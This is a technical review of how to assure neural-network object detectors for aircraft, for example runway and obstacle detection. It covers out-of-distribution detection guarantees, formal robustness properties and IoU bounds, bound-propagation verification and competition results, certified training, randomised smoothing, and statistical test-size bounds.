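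The compatibility condition is more promising. It requires a single rule that is close to the best possible both for the known items and for every distribution of unknown items that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A balloon might differ enough, but an unfamiliar type of helicopter probably would not. However, detectors are also most likely to leave objects without a box when they are unlike the known classes.

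*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a somewhat more optimistic conclusion by separating two kinds of learnability. Uniform learnability means developers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm eventually stops with a good rule, but nobody can set a limit beforehand on how many examples it will need.

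| Condition | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance between known and unknown items | Yes | Yes, if the known items lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for known or unknown items | Yes | Yes, if the known items lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and known items with a density that fill a convex region | Yes | No |

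The first row also disproves a conjecture in Fang and colleagues' earlier paper. The uniform kind is far more useful for assurance, since a company cannot plan or budget for a data set of unknown size.

In the minimum-distance case, a simple algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within that distance of a known example. It never accepts an unknown object, and false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the known region. Filling that region can take a huge number of examples, because dividing the range of each of 100 features into just two halves produces 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cells. Real images probably occupy only a tiny fraction of these cells, but developers would still need to know the minimum distance to objects that nobody has seen.

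### Guarantees that use human labels

Later methods avoid needing to know α by having people label items during operation. The system of Vishwakarma and colleagues starts by flagging every input and sending it to an expert. It uses the inputs that the expert confirms as unknown to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold. It then adds a safety margin to this estimate and relaxes its threshold only as far as the total stays below a set limit, such as 5%. Once the system begins accepting inputs as known, the expert still checks a random fraction p of them. Each unknown input found this way counts 1/p times in the estimate, to represent those that nobody checked.

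The margin is

ψ = √((3c/N) × [2 ln ln(3cN/2) + ln(2L/δ)])

where N is the number of confirmed unknown inputs, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and c equals 1 while the expert labels everything. With 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the margin falls below 5% only after about 18,300 confirmed unknown inputs. If one input in 100 is unknown, the expert must label about 1.8 million inputs before the system can accept any on its own. This is many more than the 74,000 calculated earlier, partly because the margin has to remain valid at every moment while the data accumulate.

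The approach suits medical scans, which a doctor can review before anyone acts on them. A collision-avoidance system must act immediately, but developers could run the detector on ordinary flights without letting it control anything, and have people label the recordings afterwards. If those people looked at whole images, they would also find the unknown objects that had no box, and could count them as missed. The resulting miss rate would be accurate, but it might be too high for any threshold to correct. For example, if 60% of unknown objects have no box, no threshold on the anomaly score can bring the miss rate below 60%.

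The guarantee still assumes that inputs are independent and that the distribution of unknown inputs is fixed. For changing distributions, Vishwakarma and colleagues propose using only recent labels, which shortens the time the miss rate stays above the limit.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the labels to retrain the anomaly score, so that fewer known inputs need checking. Its proof covers a version that estimates the miss rate only from labels collected after the latest retraining, so the threshold must be set again from new labels each time the score changes. This proof too requires a fixed distribution. When new kinds of unknown input appear, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the system has adapted. For an aircraft, that period would include its first encounters with a new type of object, when a guarantee would be most valuable.

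## Stating robustness as a checkable property

A guaranteed detection rate is an average over objects from a fixed distribution. Formal verification does not assume a fixed distribution, because it proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a chosen set. Engineers first have to define that set and what counts as correct behaviour, and researchers have done this for object detectors in several ways that are not equivalent.

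### From one label to many boxes

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) writes the general problem as

for all x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is a condition on the output. A proof covers every input in X, while a test checks the condition for only one. Verification tools usually search X for a counterexample, an input that breaks the condition. Showing that none exists proves the property.

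For classifiers, the most studied property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ whose correct class is c. The classifier is locally robust at x₀ if it assigns class c to every image x with

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Under the most common measure of distance, this means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. These altered images form the perturbation set.

A detector outputs many boxes, so its robustness can't be stated as keeping a single label constant. One small YOLO network that researchers use to compare verification tools returns five boxes for each of 169 grid cells, or 845 boxes described by 21,125 numbers. The box coordinates also vary continuously, so almost any change to the image moves a box slightly. A robustness property therefore has to include a tolerance, because every detector would fail a property that allowed no movement.

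Duplicate removal also keeps or discards each box depending on the scores of neighbouring boxes, and the correct number of boxes differs from image to image.

### Three published properties

Cohen and colleagues define box stability for an image s₀ with one runway:

min IoU(b¹(s), b_true) ≥ t, over all s in Ω(s₀)

Ω(s₀) is the perturbation set, b_true is the true box, and b¹(s) is the box with the highest objectness score in the altered image s. The property requires the top-scoring box to overlap the true box by at least t in every altered image. A detector that is consistently wrong does not pass, because its output is compared with the true box rather than with its original output.

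The second property comes from an annual competition for verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe it in words for the small YOLO network above. In symbols, it amounts to

for all x in Ω(x₀), some box b has conf_b(x) > τ and class_b(x) = c

At least one box must still predict the object with a confidence above the threshold τ. The description sets no minimum IoU. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) points out that the competition's questions concern specific anchor boxes and class predictions, so location seems to matter only through the choice of anchors. The 2026 competition used the same property for 72 test cases, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

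Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024), in *ROSAR*, wrote the third property for a detector that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. It applies to one chosen box b whose correct class is p:

for all x in Ω(x₀), obj_b(x) ≥ ξ and score_p(x) > score_l(x) for every other class l

The property requires the box's objectness to stay at or above the threshold ξ and its class to stay the same. It places no condition on the box's coordinates. Aubard and colleagues lacked the computing resources to prove the property, so they searched for counterexamples instead and treated it as satisfied if two minutes of searching found none.

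### Outputs that pass one property and fail another

Suppose the true box around a runway is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. On the original image, the detector outputs box A, which matches the true box exactly and has a score of 0.9. "Runway" is the only class, all thresholds are 0.5, and one score serves as both objectness and confidence. The table shows four possible outputs for a slightly darkened version of the image.

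| Output on the darker image | Box stability | Competition property | Sonar property for box A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moves 40 pixels sideways and scores 0.8 | Fails (IoU 0.43) | Holds | Holds |
| A stays in place, but its score falls to 0.3, still the highest | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| A falls to 0.4, and a neighbouring box with an IoU of 0.8 rises to 0.7 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| A stays in place and scores 0.8, but a box on a motorway rises to 0.85 | Fails | Holds | Holds |

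The first output satisfies two of the three properties but would send the next stage of the landing system to the wrong part of the image. The second satisfies box stability, but the detector would discard the box, so the aircraft would receive no detection. The third violates the sonar property but is harmless, because another box has replaced the original one. In the fourth, the aircraft receives two runway detections, and the false one has the higher score.

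Brückner and colleagues combine the requirements and count a detector's output as correct if it contains exactly one box after duplicate removal, with the right class, a high enough class score and a high enough IoU. Of the four outputs, only the harmless third one passes. They also show a real failure, in which a perturbation reduced the IoU of a runway box from 0.89 to 0.11. Their definition is the most useful of these for a runway detector, although it covers only images with a single object. Their method also assumes that duplicate removal simply keeps the highest-scoring box.

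A property proved for the detector's raw boxes may not hold for the output the aircraft receives, because duplicate removal (non-maximum suppression) can delete the box that the proof covers. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) gives an example in which one box is guaranteed to contain the whole object, but standard non-maximum suppression may keep a higher-scoring neighbour that has no such guarantee. The paper therefore replaces the suppression rule. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* keeps the standard rule and considers whether a valid object can disappear from the final output, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

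### Choosing the perturbation set

The same robustness property can be easy or impossible to satisfy, depending on which altered images it covers. The sets of altered images below are simple enough to define exactly.

| Change | Images in the set | Numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (Cohen and colleagues) | Each pixel value is within ε of the original | 196,608 for a 256 × 256 colour image |
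| Brightness (Cohen and colleagues) | The same amount is added to every pixel value | 1 |
| Contrast (Cohen and colleagues) | Every pixel value is multiplied by the same factor | 1 |
| Proportional noise (Aubard and colleagues) | Each pixel value is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the original | One per pixel value |
| Dark lines (Aubard and colleagues) | Pixel values in chosen rows are between ε times the original and the original | One per pixel value in those rows |

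The dark lines imitate a real fault that sometimes occurred in a storm, when the sonar left the water and recorded nothing. Proportional noise would be a poor fit for a night approach because it allows almost no change in the darkest parts of the image.

Pixel noise is the most demanding set for a given ε because it includes every brightness change up to ε, along with patterns that no camera is likely to produce. Proofs for noise therefore tend to cover only tiny changes. The largest noise that Cohen and colleagues applied to runway images was 0.002. An ordinary 8-bit camera records brightness in 255 steps, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about half a step. Their largest brightness change, 0.02, is about five steps, probably still much less than the effect of a passing cloud.

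Weather is harder to describe. A common simple model of fog mixes each pixel value x_i with a grey value A:

x_i′ = e^(−βd_i) × x_i + (1 − e^(−βd_i)) × A

The fog formula needs the fog's density, β, which is a single number, and the distance d_i to whatever each pixel shows, which an ordinary photograph does not record. The formula also leaves out the halo that fog produces around runway lights. A proof based on it would cover fog as the formula describes it, which may differ from the fog at a particular airport. Blur is easier to model because each new pixel value is a weighted average of its neighbours. Brückner and colleagues include motion blur in their tests.

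A change of viewpoint alters the property itself, because the runway moves in the image. Cohen and colleagues assume that the true box stays still. The blog post *VerifIoU* calls this natural for brightness and contrast, and describes geometric changes as an open question. Consider a camera whose image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. Turning it by 0.3 degrees shifts the scene by about 20 pixels. A distant runway 20 pixels wide would no longer overlap its old box at all, so a perfect detector would fail. The true box has to move with the camera angle θ:

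IoU(b¹(x_θ), b_true(θ)) ≥ t, for all θ in the chosen range

Engineers also need a way to produce the image x_θ for every angle, including parts of the scene that the original photograph did not show. One competition benchmark, for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, uses a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. Varying only four numbers keeps the set of possible images manageable, but a proof covers only the generated images, not what a real camera would see. Another benchmark simulates camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in detailed three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes.

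### Who sets the threshold, and at what distance

Cohen and colleagues used t = 0.5, the usual threshold for detectors, but did not settle which threshold a landing system needs or from what distance the detector should be stable. Under EASA's process, the applicant would have to propose and justify both values. The justification should be based on what the rest of the landing system needs.

IoU is a poor measure here because the second stage needs all of the runway's corners inside the predicted box. If the true box is 100 by 50 pixels, a predicted box that misses a 20-pixel strip at one end has an IoU of 0.8 but cuts off at least one corner. A box of 140 by 70 pixels around the same centre contains the whole runway, but its IoU is only 0.51. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore accept the box that cuts off a corner and reject the one that contains the whole runway. Requiring the predicted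 box to contain the true box and stay within a size limit would suit the task better.

A fixed threshold also allows the same sideways error in metres throughout an approach. At t = 0.5, a box of the right size can be off sideways by up to a third of its width. If the box spans 45 metres on the ground, this is 15 metres whether the aircraft is 6,000 or 280 metres away. The aircraft has much more time to correct an error at 6,000 metres, so a single threshold is likely to be too strict at the start of the approach or too loose at the end.

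Cohen and colleagues found that their small test network was unstable when the aircraft was too far from the runway. In one image, they could guarantee an IoU of only 0.34 under a brightness change of 0.002. Their images were taken about 600 to 2,000 metres before the runway, so they did not cover most of the 6,000-metre approach in *LARD 2.0*. An applicant could apply the requirement only closer to the runway, but the aircraft would then need another source of guidance until it got there.

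### Several objects and invented boxes

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines properties for any number of objects. The true boxes are G_1, G_2 and so on, and the detected boxes are D_1, D_2 and so on.

- No missed objects: there are at least as many detected boxes as true ones, and for every G_i some D_j has IoU(G_i, D_j) > τ.
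- No wrong labels: the same, and D_j also has the class of G_i.
- No invented objects: there are no more detected boxes than true ones, and for every D_j some G_i has the same class and IoU(D_j, G_i) > τ.

The first definition can be met even when the detector finds only one box for two people. Suppose the two stand close together below an air taxi, so that their true boxes overlap. One detected box between them could exceed the threshold for both. A false box elsewhere would then bring the total to two, and the property would hold. Matching each detected box to at most one person, as ordinary test scores do, would prevent this.

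Elboher and colleagues did not formalise duplicate removal, so they verified only the case of one true box and one detected box. In that case, a detector that invents a box also misses the real object, and the property cannot cover a runway box drawn on a motorway when no runway is in view. A separate property for that error is easy to state. It requires every box to score below the confidence threshold in every altered version of an image without a runway. For a landing system, this would be a valuable addition to box stability.

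### Sequences of frames and the rest of the system

A detector can satisfy box stability in every frame and still produce a box that jumps between frames. If a box 100 pixels wide is 20 pixels too far left in one frame and 20 too far right in the next, its IoU with the true box is 0.67 both times. The IoU between the two predicted boxes is only 0.43, and the calculated position of the aircraft could jump with them. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) treats consistency as a separate property for this reason, and notes that improving accuracy does not necessarily improve consistency.

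A property that compares two frames has to apply the same network twice. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original language for writing properties could not express this. A new version in 2026 allows a property to include several networks and non-linear operations, such as those in IoU.

*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) criticises competition methods more generally for treating networks in isolation. Cohen and colleagues did try to combine their results with published ones for a second network, which locates points on the runway. The first network tolerated noise of 0.0002 and the second only 0.00000001, so they used the smaller figure for the whole system, an approach they called naive. This approach also omits the first stage's effect on the second. Noise can move the first network's box within its tolerance, which changes the cropped image that the second network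 receives, and a proof for one fixed crop does not cover the others.

### Objects of unknown type

All three published properties need a correct answer for the original image. When a balloon appears in front of an air-traffic detector, none of the detector's classes is correct. Engineers could instead write a negative property requiring that, in every altered version of the image, no box that overlaps the balloon by at least 0.5 has both a known label and a score above the threshold. If the detector must also find the balloon, they can require a box marked "unknown".

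Either property could be checked, but only if someone supplies a picture of a balloon and draws the true bounding box. The proof would then cover that balloon, in that place, under small changes in light or noise. It would not cover a different balloon or an advertising banner.

A larger perturbation set could cover objects that nobody has anticipated. Engineers could let every pixel in a small square take any value and require the detector to keep finding the runway. The set would then include every object that could fill the square, such as a lorry or a flock of birds. It would also include a small picture of another runway, which might reasonably get the highest score. The engineers would have to repeat the proof for every position and size of the square. Even a successful proof would show only that unknown objects do not stop the detector from finding the runway, not that the detector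 can find those objects.

### Whether local robustness is worth proving

The main objection to these properties is that they cover very little of what a detector will see. Cohen and colleagues selected 40 runway images. Brückner and colleagues used 50 images per data set, chosen from those the detector already handled correctly. Each proof covers only a tiny region around one image. Even the next frame of the same approach would almost certainly lie outside that region, because some pixel on the runway's edge would change by more than 0.002. A detector could therefore pass on every sampled image and still fail at an airport outside the sample.

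Cohen and colleagues call stability a minimal requirement for having some confidence in the system. If a detector fails to detect the runway in slightly darker light, and that light is within the operational design domain, then the detector does not work throughout its domain. One counterexample is enough to show this, but an ordinary test set might not contain one.

This defence works well for brightness and contrast properties, because every image in those sets could plausibly occur, but it is weaker for pixel noise. A pixel-noise counterexample may depend on an exact pattern across 196,608 values that no camera would produce, so a detector could fail the property and still be correct on every image it processes in service. An applicant who treats local robustness as a necessary condition therefore has to show that the perturbation set contains only images from the operational design domain,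 and that the threshold is no stricter than the aircraft needs.

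## Proving robustness by bounding the network's outputs

Verification tools calculate bounds that the detector's outputs cannot cross for any image in a perturbation set. If every output within those bounds meets the requirement, so does the detector's output for every image in the set. Engineers use bounds because they cannot run the detector on every image. Even a brightness change, which is a single number, can take infinitely many values within a range.

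The bounds are usually wider than the range of outputs the images produce. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, call a proof method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A method that relies on loose bounds can be sound without being complete, so the detector may satisfy a property that the method fails to prove.

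### A network with two neurons

Most of the networks in this section use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A very small network might have one input x, a brightness change between −1 and 1, and the output

y = 2 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 1 at x = 0 and rises to 2 at both ends of the input interval, so its true range is 1 to 2.

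Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation in a network. For example, a small network might compute y = 2ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) for an input x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) then lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(1 − x) lies between 0 and 2, so the method bounds y between 0 and 4. The upper bound is twice the true maximum because the method adds the largest values of the two terms, even though ReLU(x) is largest at x = 1 and ReLU(1 − x) is largest at x = −1.

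CROWN, a more precise method, expresses each bound as a straight-line function of the input. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly 1 − x. The upper bound becomes

y ≤ 2 × (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x) = 2

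The x terms cancel, and the bound is exact. In a larger network, CROWN works backwards from the output to the pixels, so the effects of one pixel along different paths can cancel in the same way. Brückner and colleagues explain that plain intervals are loose because they cannot capture such dependencies.

The lower bound, y ≥ 1 + (2α − 1)x, depends on the slope α. Its lowest value is 0 when α is 0 or 1, but rises to the exact value of 1 when α is 0.5, so some tools search for the best slopes. A tool can also split the problem into negative and positive x. The function is linear on each half, so the bounds are exact again.

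| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 4 |
| CROWN with a slope of 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CROWN with a slope of 0.5, or after splitting | 1 | 2 |

Repeated splitting, known as branch and bound, can make a method complete given enough time. But the number of cases can double with every neuron split, so splitting 40 neurons could produce about a trillion cases.

### From box edges to IoU

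Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, verify box stability in two steps. An existing tool first calculates an interval for each of the four box coordinates. Their own method then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those intervals could have with the true box. A later version of the work, *VerifIoU*, appeared at an avionics conference in 2025.

Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 pixels in both directions, and each predicted edge is within 1 pixel of the true one. The simplest way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to its formula:

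1. The predicted box is 8 to 12 pixels wide and high, so its area is between 64 and 144.
2. The overlap is 8 to 10 pixels wide and high, so its area is between 64 and 100.
3. The union is the true area plus the predicted area minus the overlap, which is at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
4. The IoU is therefore at least 64/180, or 0.36.

(The formula printed in the March 2024 paper adds the overlap in the last step instead of subtracting it, which appears to be a misprint.)

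This bound is too low for the same reason that intervals failed on the two neurons. It combines an area of 144, which requires the largest possible box, with an overlap of 64, which requires the smallest. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 100/64, or 1.56, although an IoU cannot exceed 1.

Cohen and colleagues show that the IoU falls as any edge moves away from its true position while the others stay fixed. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check. The table shows three of them.

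| Predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, from 11 to 19 in both directions | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| Shifted, from 11 to 21 in both directions | 81 | 119 | 0.68 |
| Largest, from 9 to 21 in both directions | 100 | 144 | 0.69 |

The other 13 boxes all have an IoU of at least 0.64. At a threshold of 0.5, this calculation certifies the box, but the naive one does not. Elboher and colleagues instead add the IoU formula to the network as extra layers, so that existing tools can process it. According to Brückner and colleagues, that approach also gives loose bounds on the formula's individual operations.

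The 0.64 minimum is exact for the given intervals but may be lower than the detector's true worst case. If the altered images shift the box without changing its size, the smallest box never occurs and the true minimum is 0.68. Detectors such as YOLO predict a box's centre, width and height rather than its edges, so Brückner and colleagues bound the IoU directly from those four numbers. Their method has to check up to 169 combinations, but in their tests it more than halved the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

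### The runway experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavik's domestic airport in clear weather, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. Their network had three convolutional layers and returned only the four coordinates of one box, with no confidence score or duplicate removal. It was therefore far simpler than the detectors engineers would put in an aircraft. The table shows the share of boxes with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5 when CROWN supplied the intervals.

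| Change to the image | Naive IoU bound | Exact IoU bound |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise of 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness change of 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness change of 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness change of 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

These percentages match a sample of 36 images, not 40, so 97.2% is probably 35 out of 36.

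Both steps need tight bounds. When plain intervals replaced CROWN in the first step, no box was certified, even with the exact IoU bound. A mixture of intervals and CROWN, which needs less computation than CROWN alone, certified 8.3% of boxes at the lowest noise level. The IoU calculation took very little time compared with the first step, so there is no good reason to use the naive version.

The amounts of noise are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, and noise of 0.0008 is about a fifth. An 8-bit camera cannot record such a small change. The brightness results are more meaningful, but even a change of 0.008 is only about two grey levels.

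The true boxes ranged in size from 70 to 706 pixels. If these figures are areas, as seems likely, the boxes were roughly equivalent to squares of 8 × 8 to 27 × 27 pixels. To guarantee an IoU of 0.5, each edge of the smallest square must stay within about 1.2 pixels of its true position, compared with 3.9 pixels for the largest. This tighter tolerance probably explains part of the network's weakness far from the runway. Every box in the main test passed at a brightness change of 0.002, but one distant image had a guaranteed IoU of only 0.34 at that level, so it was probably not part of the test.

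A landing system also needs proofs for its later stages. The table applies Cohen and colleagues' smaller-tolerance rule to brightness, using Kouvaros and colleagues' 2023 results for the network that locates key points on the runway.

| Share of images certified for each network | Box network | Key-point network | Smaller tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
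| 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

The last two rows overstate what the combination proves. If each network fails on a different fifth of the images, only 60% pass both stages, not 80%. Even the first row does not account for the box network's effect on the second network's input.

### Proofs for larger detectors

Brückner and colleagues verified detectors much closer to those in everyday use. They trained SSD, a one-stage detector with 11.3 million weights, and YOLOv3-tiny, with 8.7 million, to find runways in images of 128 × 128 pixels. The table shows for how many of 50 images the tool proved the detector robust to a brightness change, for how many it found a counterexample, and the average time per image.

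| Brightness change | SSD: proved / disproved | SSD: time | YOLOv3-tiny: proved / disproved | YOLOv3-tiny: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48 / 2 | 29 s | 50 / 0 | 10 s |
| 0.05 | 45 / 5 | 405 s | 50 / 0 | 108 s |
| 0.1 | 40 / 10 | 731 s | 50 / 0 | 191 s |
| 0.3 | 9 / 41 | 458 s | 42 / 8 | 381 s |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, which a camera could plausibly encounter in service. This is a large advance on the earlier runway experiment, and verification gave a definite answer for every image in the table.

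The improvement came partly from splitting. When Brückner and colleagues replaced their own IoU bounds with those of Cohen and colleagues, the total time hardly changed, because tighter bounds avoided some splits but took longer to calculate. The choice of IoU bound therefore matters less in a tool that can split the problem, as long as the bound is not as loose as the naive one.

The design of the detector matters more. Most detectors of this kind use max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of a grid. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, which is linear and needs no approximation. At 64 × 64 pixels and a brightness change of 0.3, their tool proved robustness for all 50 images in an average of 56 seconds. With max pooling, it proved robustness for 15, disproved it for two and reached the 30-minute limit on each of the other 33. AP at the 0.5 pass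 mark was almost the same, at 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. Developers who plan for verification from the start may therefore lose very little accuracy.

These results are also limited to changes in brightness, contrast and motion blur, which a few numbers can describe, and do not cover pixel noise. At 64 × 64 pixels, the team cropped the images so that each runway was at least 10 pixels in size, which excludes the distant runways where proofs are hardest. The method handles only one object per image and simplifies duplicate removal. Newer versions of YOLO use attention layers (the main component of transformers) or predict boxes without anchors, and Brückner and colleagues describe both as highly challenging for current tools. A detector that needs no duplicate removal, such as YOLO26, avoids only one of these obstacles.

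### The verification competition

The annual competition for verification tools is the best independent check on what these tools can do. Kaulen and colleagues report that organisers ran the 2025 entries on hardware of equal cost, with a six-hour total time limit per benchmark. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with adjustable slopes and splitting, won the main track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on linear bounds and branch-and-bound search, run on graphics processors.

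Object detection is still a marginal topic in this field. All three detection benchmarks were in the extended track, which was for problems that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track. Of the seven ranked tools, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered every benchmark. The small YOLO network takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. A network from Collins Aerospace is more realistic, with 1.8 million weights and about 1.2 million input values, enough for a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels.

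Verification is less advanced for transformers. The two in the competition had only two or three layers and classified images of 32 × 32 pixels. Verification tools had 100 seconds to check robustness to noise of one grey level. Both transformers had been simplified for verification, and the better one classified only 62% of unaltered images correctly. A transformer-based detector for an aircraft would be much larger and would also output bounding boxes.

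Verification tools can be wrong. In the main track, the organisers recorded five incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT and two from CORA, another tool based on bounds, but none from α,β-CROWN. They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Aviation developers convert the trained network for different hardware, so an applicant would have to show that the proof also covers the rounding in the converted version. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future tools produce proofs that other software can check.

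### Training for tighter bounds

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight. Certified training adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × worst-case loss

The ordinary loss measures the error on the original image. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the error over the whole perturbation set, calculated by bound propagation at every training step. A larger weight w on the worst-case loss favours stability over accuracy on unaltered images. One of the competition's transformers used w = 0.01.

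Plain intervals are more useful than the runway results suggest, because training can adjust the network until the intervals become reasonably tight. Cohen and colleagues propose certified training to remedy their network's weakness at long range, but they have not tested it in this experiment. Their IoU bound takes little enough computation to calculate repeatedly during training. Even if certified training worked, its guarantees would cover only the training images and their altered versions, so engineers would still need to verify the detector on separate images.

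### Median smoothing

Bound propagation requires suitable bounds for every operation in a network. Randomised smoothing only requires running the network many times, so it also works for large detectors with duplicate removal. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, adapted it to object detection in four steps:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
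2. Remove most of the noise with a second network, then run the detector on every copy.
3. Match the boxes across copies by label and position.
4. Return the median of each coordinate.

The median suits boxes better than the mean because a few wildly misplaced boxes hardly affect it. It also comes with a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the added noise, and let ε limit the size of any change to the original image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. After any such change, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original results:

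p_low = Φ(−ε/σ) and p_high = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives 7.5% and 92.5%. Suppose 7.5% of the copies place a runway's left edge below pixel 98, and 92.5% place it below pixel 103. No allowed change can then move the median outside the range from 98 to 103. With such a range for every edge, checking 16 boxes again gives the worst IoU.

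Because 2,000 copies give only an estimate of these percentiles, Chiang and colleagues widen the range until each bound holds with 99.999% confidence. Here they would use roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the sorted values instead of the 150th and 1,850th. At 30 images a second and one such bound per image, about one bound an hour could be wrong. A wrong bound does not necessarily mean a wrong box, but this confidence level does not establish a failure rate suitable for aviation.

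The team tested three detectors on 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | AP without smoothing | AP with smoothing | Guaranteed AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduced the original AP by about a third or more, and almost none of the remaining AP was guaranteed. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the guaranteed figures are far below what real uses require. The smoothed detectors are probably more robust than these figures indicate, since a deliberate attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 reduced recall by only 1.1%.

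The allowed changes are also small when they affect the whole image. A 640 × 480 colour image has 921,600 pixel values, the square root of which is 960, so a uniform brightness change can be at most 0.36/960, or about 0.0004, per value. This is about a tenth of a grey level, the same as the lowest noise in the runway table.

Computing time is another obstacle to using smoothing in flight. The guarantee applies to the median box, not the original detector's box, so the aircraft would have to run the detector 2,000 times on every image. Even with the fastest YOLO26 model, which takes 1.7 milliseconds per run, this would take 3.4 seconds, during which the camera would record another 102 images.

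*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* avoids this cost by analysing the original detector before it enters service. The method estimates the range of the detector's outputs under randomly drawn changes to the image, formally verifies duplicate removal within those ranges, and refines them where they are too wide. It scales to practical YOLO models, but Brückner and colleagues object that its certificates are unsound, even for small models. A rare harmful change could produce outputs outside the estimated ranges. This risk may be acceptable for sensor noise with a well-measured distribution, but not when an attacker can search for such a change.

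None of these methods comes close to covering an arbitrary object in part of the image. A square of 20 × 20 colour pixels has 1,200 values, and if each could change by up to 1, the total change could reach √1,200, or about 35. That is nearly 100 times the limit in the smoothing experiment. Chiang and colleagues mention that their work might be extended to small altered patches by using a different form of smoothing.

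## Statistical evidence from test data

A formal proof covers every altered version of one image, while a test set covers one version each of many scenes. What test results show about future flights therefore depends on how developers collected the images.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

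(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. The table applies the rule to the failure-probability targets for aircraft systems, assuming four-hour flights with one landing each.

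| Class of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free flight hours needed | Failure-free landings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 7.5 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 750 million |

A single aircraft would take about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours. Road vehicles would also need very long tests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. A self-driving car would need to drive 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to support a claim of the same rate.

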